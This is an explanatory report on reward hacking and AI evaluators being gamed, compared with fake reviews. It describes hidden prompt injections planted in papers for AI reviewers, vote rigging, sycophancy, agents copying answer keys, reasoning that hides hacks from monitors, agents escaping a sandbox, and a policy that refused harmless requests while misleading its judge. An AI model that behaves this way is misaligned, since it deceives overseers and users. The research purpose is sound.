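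4. When the hacker starts getting past the auditor, the auditor trains again. It also revisits old exploits so that it doesn't forget them.
5. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the auditor and train a new policy with the reward

reward score × A^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the penalty is. In a test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, while the reward model gave both groups about 0.9. With γ at 2, an answer at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. (The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would make a suspicious answer look better.)

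The next table compares this method with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hardcoding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Code tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
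| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained once on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the hacking and kept nearly all of the helpfulness, and the results were similar for two other models. It was less effective against kinds of hacking it hadn't trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy greatly reduced excess length but reduced code gaming only from 61% to 48%. Hacking also spread between tasks. When a hacker trained only on code gaming, its sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%.

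GPT-4 decided which programs counted as gaming, so the gaming column depends on an AI judge. The auditor's genuine examples came from a preference dataset and its exploits came from the hacker, so the auditor may have learned partly to recognise each example's source. Classifiers trained on commissioned hotel reviews probably did the same. Recognising the source would inflate the detection scores more than the training results.

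It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. The proxy and true quality did not diverge during normal training. Beigi and colleagues called retraining the reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but their auditor is also frozen in the second stage. They argued that the auditor can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it. A stronger test would train a new hacker against the finished auditor.

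### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained reward models, so an answer has to fool most of them. In the comparison above, the ensemble reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.8% and code gaming from 56.9% to 40.6%, but it also lowered helpfulness by 12 points.

Averaging works only on errors that the models don't share. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error variance of

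σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.5, five models cut the variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same preferences tend to make the same mistakes, and optimization pushes the policy toward those mistakes. Beigi and colleagues gave this explanation for the limits of a related defence based on finding answers on which reward models disagree. They did not test how the ensemble's advantage changes under much stronger optimization, but the formula suggests that the shared errors would remain exploitable.

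### Judges that reason before grading

An AI judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general requests with no answer key in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large model with public weights. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades, some directly and some after reasoning, then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges.

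The policies hacked every judge that graded without reasoning. Using a bigger judge delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The gold judge's scores for policies trained against reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. The same trick misled the gold judge, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against it, and GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. On the creative writing section of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the small policy ahead of several much stronger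 models.

Longer training therefore undid the gain, but the gold scores did not show it. This is a problem for the whole experimental design that began with Gao and colleagues, because a gold curve turns down only if the gold model gives the bad answers low scores. If the gold model shares the proxy's weakness, its scores will show overoptimization as improvement.

Choosing a judge by its score on a fixed test would also have led to the wrong choice. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge rated policies trained against the smaller judge highly and those trained against the larger one poorly. Reasoning helped only when the small judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and longer reasoning worked better. Liu and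 colleagues may therefore have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skill, which could explain why the same trick fooled both judges.

### Giving the judge an opponent's argument

In debate training, a second player criticises each answer before the judge grades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argued against the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25.

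Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or the critic. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues thought it mattered more that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't see when quality starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

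Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would delay hacking with any method, but it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with limits, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Instructions to be honest made no difference, because the reward favoured attacking every solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic even invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply offset much of that weakness, but the judge still got worse as training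 continued. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics problems, found that debate made solvers more accurate but that critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

### Refreshing the evaluator

Platforms keep retraining their filters, and AI developers can likewise collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and update the evaluator as training goes on. The experimental evidence for this is thinner than for the other defences. Gao and colleagues only calculated what it might achieve. If developers split the training into k equal parts and refresh the reward model before each one, their formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

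R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25 again, the true reward peaks at about 5, at d = 20, with a single reward model. With four reward models used in succession, it would reach about 12 at the same total distance. This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up. The researchers did not test these assumptions.

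Beigi and colleagues tested a more modest version, in which they retrained the reward model once on the hacker's answers. This reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 32.3%, which was better than averaging several reward models but much worse than using the auditor.

Fixing one flaw at a time may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the policy had first exploited and restarted training. Both times the policy exploited a different pattern instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in one of the two runs.

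In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn of a subtler failure, in which the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other and end up sharing blind spots. This is most likely when the new labels come from another AI judge. Fresh human labels or answer keys add information from outside the loop, although people can be fooled too.

### From small models to frontier training

Small models make controlled experiments practical. The whole study by Lyu and colleagues took about 242 hours of GPU time, less than many single training runs at a large laboratory. That let the researchers change one thing at a time and write down their predictions in advance, which makes their evidence on cause and effect unusually good. Mathematics problems with known answers also let researchers count the judge's mistakes exactly.

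The effect of scale on these numbers is less certain. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak quality at almost the same KL divergence, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator. The policy that fooled GPT-4.1 had only 8 billion parameters and found its strategy through trial and error, so that kind of manipulation doesn't require a frontier model.

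Rare loopholes are a particular worry because a pattern that appeared five times in 76,800 answers would appear about 5,000 times in a run with a thousand times as many. But ordinary answers would increase in the same proportion, so a few hundred rewards for an exploit might no longer be enough to make the policy adopt it. A more capable policy could also produce exploits outside the 14 patterns, which an audit that looks only for known patterns would miss.

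Among the experiments with AI judges, the debate study comes closest to commercial training because of the size of its policy. But debate may work better or worse on other tasks than it did on the study's mathematics problems. In a dispute over whether an essay is fair or a business plan is sound, the judge has no definite answer to rely on, so persuasive nonsense may work better than it does in algebra. Debate might do better on tasks where exposing an error is enough. The judge in the study had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a critic who found a real error in the reasoning hadn't settled that, because a flawed solution can still end in the right number.

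## Cases of AI evaluators being gamed in real use

In the training experiments, researchers knew the right answers and could check when a policy stopped producing them. Companies and journals that use AI evaluators usually don't have the right answers to check against, so they tend to discover gaming late or by luck. Sometimes people write text to sway an evaluator that somebody else runs, as sellers do with a review site's filter. In other cases, a training process finds the evaluator's weak spots without anyone intending to cheat.

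We can't tell from these cases how common gaming is. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats reports of advanced models exploiting their tests as examples under particular conditions rather than estimates of prevalence.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review a manuscript before they accept it, and some reviewers now paste the manuscript into a language model. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to such models in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of these instructions and found 18 such papers.

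Researchers hid instructions in their manuscripts using white text or a microscopic font. A person sees a blank margin, but a language model receives the characters without their colour or size. It also receives the manuscript and the reviewer's request as one run of text, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Job applicants had already used the same trick on software that screens résumés.

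Ten of the 18 papers told the model only to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a list of harmless weaknesses, such as the formatting of figures. That version is the cleverest because an editor might distrust a review with no criticism.

Nobody has shown that hidden prompts got any of the 18 papers a better review, which would require knowing whether the reviewers used AI. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (Collu et al., 2025) tested one of the prompts that authors had really used. The model mentioned negatives despite being told not to, and it gave a positive review both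 with and without the prompt.

A line of white text is free, though, unlike a recruited review, so even a small chance of success could tempt an author who doesn't expect to get caught. If one reviewer in ten relied on a language model, a paper with three reviewers would have a 27% chance of getting at least one who did.

Some authors admitted that the prompts were inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Others defended the prompts as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules against using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would not need to help the author. Telling the model to review a different paper, for example, would expose the reviewer just as well. Seven papers contained an identical sentence, so some authors may have copied the idea without much thought.

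The count of 18 is a lower bound, because an author could hide a prompt in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses prompts worded differently. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, most of which serve the social and medical sciences, so the practice may have been limited to computer science.

Hidden text is fairly easy to catch once a journal looks for it. Software can extract the text from the file, read the text from an image of each page, and flag any difference between the two. Journals can also use hidden text themselves to detect reviews written with a language model. Lin suggests hiding a harmless instruction that makes the model replace some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which an editor can then search for in the finished review.

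Rules on AI in peer review vary. In July 2025, Lin found that the publisher Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. Authors have more reason to try to game an official AI reviewer than the occasional human who passes the work to an AI, but the conference can screen manuscripts before giving them to the model.

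Authors can also sway an AI reviewer with text that everyone can see. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes controlled studies in which changing a paper's presentation led to better judgments even though the evidence was no better. In other studies, researchers repeatedly revised a manuscript using an AI reviewer's feedback until it scored well. Comparing the file with the page image won't catch these revisions, and an editor can't easily distinguish them from an honest effort to write more clearly.

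The survey found good evidence that manipulation happens and that conferences respond with new rules, but little direct evidence of how authors respond to those rules. Given how Amazon sellers adapted, it is reasonable to expect authors to move from hidden text to visible rewriting, but so far this is only a prediction.

### Leaderboards and shopping assistants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Companies advertise their models' ranks, so they have a reason to game them.

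*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) showed how someone could raise a model's rank with rigged votes. Hiding the models' names is weak protection, because a classifier can often recognise a model from its answers. Voting only for one's own model is slow, since any one model appears in about 1% of the contests. But the ranking formula links all the scores, so a vote between two other models can also help, for instance by lowering the score of a rival ranked just above. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank. The paper demonstrates a weakness in the site but isn't evidence that any company has exploited it.

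*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found selective submission on the site. A few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025.

Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then overstate that version's quality by about 20 points on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them would have been real, and new votes after a release would gradually remove the inflation.

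The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and it differed from the one Meta let people download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their rules. They also disputed parts of the analysis by Singh and colleagues.

Sellers could also game AI shopping assistants, but the evidence here comes from an experiment, not from observed cases of sellers doing so. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had language models shop in a mock online store and varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. The models' choices depended partly on where a product appeared on the page. When another AI made minor changes to a product's description with the buyer's preferences in mind, the product's share of purchases could rise substantially. The models also took ratings and reviews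 into account, so a recruited review could mislead a shopping assistant as well as a shopper.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

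OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Training then pushes the model the other way, although neither signal has changed. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

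OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The update did well on automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and went ahead because of their response. It measured that response partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

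After the release, users complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported. OpenAI was also monitoring early use and could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

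The thumbs data is the best-known suspected cause, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It didn't publish a comparison that removed one change at a time. The safer lesson is that even a perfect filter for fake feedback would have let all these ratings through, because they came from genuine users.

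### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Training can also game an evaluator without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that review contracts and code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best, and an AI judge supplied many of the scores.

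In one case, an AI judge compared an agent's explanations of contract problems with a human reviewer's. The optimizer began wrapping every explanation in stock phrases full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding problems did not improve. The judge's score alone would have suggested a large improvement, but Wahi could tell otherwise because the system had other evidence of whether the agent found the right problems.

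Other failures did not involve a judge. Some agents found files with the expected answers and copied them. One got a perfect score on 47 contract cases this way, but passed 68.1% without access to the files. An error in one case's answer key exposed the cheating. The key treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do, so an agent that passed must have seen the key. In another case, a software bug had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the agent's correct rules about those clauses.

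The judge itself also failed. Wahi's team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it gave exactly the reference score 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched the reference score on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories. If the first 15 were part of the full set, the judge matched on 12 of those and on only 16 (41%) of the other 39.

Some of that drop may not be due to overfitting. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, apparently the same 15, and a language model calibrated on their scores had labelled the rest. The two figures therefore measure the judge against different kinds of label. Wahi acknowledges that the paper itself argues against using a model to supply ground truth.

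The team also tried to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions. The table shows the results on all 54 directories, with average error in points on a five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
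| 4 | Written checks before grading | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score works better than telling it what to value. This is plausible, because a judge that starts with a number may then write reasons to fit it. But the gain over the original instructions is only three directories out of 54, and each figure comes from a single run.

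The broader remedy was to take the final decision away from the AI judge. Simple programs now check every proposed change and can reject it even if a language model has approved it. The system also hides some test cases from the optimizer and includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score raises an alarm. An agent that cheated on other cases but failed the impossible ones on purpose would not trigger this alarm.

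The automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 of about 50 rounds of changes. Six of those 13 had passed a language model's review and then made results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The loop sometimes helped. On the largest set of contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases the optimizer could learn from and by 10.5 on the hidden cases. There were only 19 hidden cases, so the 10.5-point gain amounts to two more passes.

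All the models came from one family, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi recorded failures as they turned up instead of searching for them systematically. The paper is therefore good evidence that these failures occur in working systems, but it provides little evidence of how often.

### Training pressure on a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training also penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

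Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

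If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, then hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is therefore mostly a change in vocabulary. A developer who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the cheating got worse. Removal counts on review sites can mislead in a similar way.

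Google's researchers re-examined an existing run to estimate how training affected the model's written reasoning, and found that mentions of hacking declined. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports their view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any model it released. We can't tell from one run and one comparison how large the effect would be elsewhere, and it may vary a good deal between models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

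## Where the two problems match and where they differ

Sellers who buy reviews cheat deliberately, whereas OpenAI's flattering update gamed an evaluator without anyone intending it to. This difference in intent is the main reason to doubt that AI developers can learn much from fake reviews, and it affects some lessons more than others.

### Whether gaming needs an opponent

A seller studies the filter, guesses how it will change, and holds back when the risk looks too high, whereas training only makes whatever scored well more likely. It would work the same way if the score were perfect. If that is all that happens, secrecy and threats are the wrong tools, and developers should concentrate on writing a better reward.

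*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on changing training incentives, presents much of this argument. It calls reward hacking a misspecified reward, because the model has found the true maximum of the score its developers wrote. Training also gave the model no sign that the developers would dislike the result, since it reinforced the behaviour each time. The essay grants only that the policy is "in some sense" an adversary of the reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise distinguishes its subject from earlier work by Hennessy and Goodhart, in which a machine learning model evaluates an agent's actions.

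*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the best reply. It describes a hypothetical regulator who has a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and who accepts whatever scores above a threshold. The proxy can fail in four ways. The examples in the table are illustrations, except the last one, on AI training.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | On a review site | In AI training |
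|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | The top-rated kettle had unusually generous early reviewers | The best-scoring answer of many owes part of its score to the reward model's noise |
| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values | A site ranks reviews by length and puts rambling ones on top | Answers keep growing after length has stopped helping |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal | A site pays for reviews, so their number no longer reflects sales | A developer rewards citations and gets more of them, but no better answers |
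| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A seller buys reviews | An agent reads the grading program to find the expected output |

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures, without an opponent. If quality and noise vary equally, for example, an answer that scores four points above average is only about two points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant think that no inexact measure can avoid this problem.

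An adversary also does its damage through the other three types of Goodhart failure. In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim wrote that failures among several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defined such failures without requiring malice. A reward model that overvalues length has the same flaw whether a person or a training algorithm exploits it.

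Researchers disagree about which type trained policies belong to. Gao and colleagues left the adversarial type out of their analysis because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the training signal itself as a possible adversary, and the table's example of the agent that reads the grading program comes from that paper. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial type is too broad, and that it depends on agents while the other types are mostly statistical. That criticism seems right, and it explains much of the disagreement.

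Comparisons with other kinds of cheating divide in a similar way. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) treats the gaming of metrics in business and in AI as one problem. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) classes keyword stuffing, in which website owners repeat search terms to rank higher, as adversarial. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, comes close to describing a policy as adversarial in the same sense. It rates the policy's incentive to exploit a reward model as high, but rates the incentive as low when a system learns by copying examples, because there is no score to raise. A policy's "incentive" therefore comes from the training method, which a developer can change.

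The security expert Bruce Schneier has compared reward hacking with fraud, but he denies that the machine intends to defraud anyone. In *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (Schneier on Security, 2022), a company celebrates an AI's new design without realizing that it is a fraud. The example is based on Volkswagen, whose engine software cheated in emissions tests. According to *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (Schneier on Security), a human engineer couldn't write such software without knowing that it was cheating, but an AI has no concept of cheating.

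This last claim is out of date. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and hacked an outside service that might hold the answers to their task. They apparently discussed the hacks openly in fairly plain English. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model a general habit of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. The updates still have no intentions, but the policy they produce may come to plan around its evaluator much as a seller does. So the lessons about weak measures already apply, and those about planning opponents apply in part, probably more so as models improve.

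### The number and price of attempts

The products for which He and colleagues saw sellers buying reviews had a mean price of $33. One small training run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers. Recruiting that many reviews would cost about $2.5 million in refunds at $33 each and take up every request in the Facebook groups for about six days.

This overstates the seller's true cost, because each recruited review is also a sale. With a gross margin of 40%, the cost is about $25.60 a review, or $2.0 million in total, and with a margin of 63%, the total is about $1.4 million. By comparison, the training run took about five hours on one graphics card. If the card rents for $2 an hour, each cent pays for about 80 answers.

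A recruited review is more useful for cheating than one of a policy's answers, because a seller aims every review at the rating, while almost all of the policy's answers are ordinary attempts at the problem. A seller can also learn a working method from one conversation with a broker, whereas a policy learns one only through repeated rewards. But a review costs more than a hundred thousand times as much as an answer, so thousands of answers can be wasted for less than the price of one review.

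Raising the price of each attempt is one of the better defences on platforms, but it fails in training because the developer pays for the attempts and wants many of them. A developer can reduce the policy's reward instead, as the KL penalty does. But strategic classification works best when changes are harder for cheats than for honest people, and the KL penalty doesn't target exploits specifically. Developers can still limit how long they train against any one evaluator, since a shorter run leaves less time to reinforce a rare exploit.

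### What the optimizer can see

A seller learns how a secret filter works mostly by seeing which reviews disappear, often weeks later. A model in training, by contrast, is scored on every answer almost immediately, so keeping the evaluator's rules secret does little to prevent gaming.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested this on process reward models, which are learned judges that score each step of an AI's reasoning. The attacks ranged from simple changes that required no knowledge of the judge, to a search that used its gradients, to full reinforcement learning. The policies trained with reinforcement learning reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

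A seller can't read the source code of Amazon's filter, but an agent that can open files can sometimes read the program that grades it on a coding task. Developers can prevent this by running the grader somewhere the agent can't access.

Secrecy works better for checks that never feed into the reward. Lyu and colleagues ran a hidden answer checker every ten steps, and the policy got no reward from it. But if a developer keeps restarting training until the hidden check looks good, they are selecting for it, and each restart makes the check a little less independent. The platforms' strategy of secrecy therefore partly applies here, for checks that developers rarely consult.

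### Who controls the optimizer

An AI developer can stop a policy, look inside it, restore an earlier copy, and repeat the same training with one thing changed, whereas Amazon can't return a seller to how it was before its first fake review. In this respect, the record from platforms makes gaming by AI look harder to address than it is.

Lyu and colleagues used this control to sample 4,000 answers from each policy before training and measure how often it produced each exploit. That sample was only about 5% of the answers in one run, but it was enough to find every pattern that could have won. Platforms can't sample a seller's decisions this way in advance.

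Developers also set the tasks, so they can remove some of the reasons to cheat. In the OpenAI incident, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, the agents' files were missing and the task was impossible, so cheating was the only way to earn the reward, and the agents could not object. Many of the tasks also trained them to hack into or out of systems, and hardly anyone was monitoring the agents.

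The essay suggests giving agents a right of appeal. An agent would submit evidence that its task is impossible, such as proof that a file is missing, along with its estimate of the probability that the appeal will succeed. A verifier that needs little compute would decide the obvious cases and pass doubtful ones up a chain that ends with a person. Training would penalize the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, known as the Brier score. An agent with a 30% chance of success would lose 0.21 on average if it said 30% and 0.57 if it said 90%, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating. To stop agents from simply never appealing, developers would force appeals at random moments and include some tasks they know to be impossible.

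The proposal is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, and an appeals process could also be gamed. Control also helps only after someone notices a problem. According to the essay, developers who patch exploits by hand are likely to lose eventually, because the range of possible exploits and the power of the search are both growing.

A developer has no such control when outsiders do the optimizing. A journal that uses an AI reviewer can't reset an author who hides instructions in a manuscript, so it is in much the same position as Tripadvisor.

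### How soon the truth arrives

Honest buyers on a review site eventually correct an inflated rating, and they do it for free. In training, how long a correction takes depends on the subject. A program can check a sum immediately, but nobody may ever check an essay unless the developer pays someone to do it. If a person needed two minutes per answer, checking all 76,800 answers from the five-hour run would take 2,560 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

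*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that the policy can collect new scores without limit, while the reward model must learn what people want from a limited supply of human labels.

Spot checks can make up for much of this. If 5% of answers use an exploit that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 200 answers has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing it. The sample would almost certainly miss an exploit that appears five times in 76,800 answers, but an exploit that rare has not yet done much harm. A developer who checks a sample every few hours and is willing to stop the run can react far sooner than Amazon does.

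Fresh labels have limits too. In the formula Gao and colleagues derived for refreshing the reward model, new labels reduce errors on unfamiliar answers but not regressional errors. People can also be fooled, as with a robot hand the same paper mentions, which was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball.

The value of fast detection carries over, then, but the supply of free corrections mostly doesn't.

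### Whether honest samples dilute the fakes

Most product reviewers are presumably honest and write independently of one another. Maio and colleagues proved that honest reviews limit how far fakes can shift the mix of reviews a platform accepts, if the platform keeps reclassifying every review. In training, a single policy writes every answer, so once it adopts an exploit, there are no independent answers to offset it.

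Early in training, the policy's own honest answers do provide some protection. In the algorithm that Lyu and colleagues used, if the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets a push of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An exploit gets a push of 2.47 when it is the only accepted answer, 0.94 when the judge also accepts three honest answers, and 0.35 when the judge also accepts six. Honest answers therefore give the most protection on easy problems, where more of them are accepted.

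The same formula works against the developer after the exploit has spread. If all eight answers are exploits and the judge accepts them all, the push is zero, so training does not move the model back toward honest work. A review site, by contrast, would still be receiving honest one-star reviews.

The lesson applies only if developers supply the honest majority themselves. They can mix human-written answers into the training data or use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to an earlier version, but both measures also hold back genuine improvement.

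### Evidence that costs something to fake

A policy has no money to spend, so evidence in AI training is protected from faking only if it is hard to produce without doing the work. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* similarly suggests that search engines choose a proxy that manipulators control as little as possible. For AI answers, the usual kinds of evidence differ a lot in how hard they are to fake.

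| Evidence | How a policy could fake it | What it leaves open when genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone, length, neat formatting | Just write that way | Almost everything |
| Written reasoning | Write plausible steps after guessing the answer | Whether the reasoning produced the answer |
| Tests the policy can see | Hardcode the expected outputs | How the program handles other inputs |
| Hidden tests, run out of the policy's reach | Get lucky, or break into the test system | Anything the tests don't cover |
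| A formal proof checked by a program | Find a bug in the checker | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |

Visible tests resemble the "Verified Purchase" label, which lost much of its value once sellers learned to meet its conditions.

Hidden tests are much better, but a policy can still pass them by luck if it makes enough attempts. A faulty program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random hidden tests. If a policy wrote 76,800 such programs, about 455 would pass. With 200 tests, only about three would. Each extra test reduces the chance of a lucky pass by the same factor, so a developer can offset a very large number of attempts with a modest number of extra tests.

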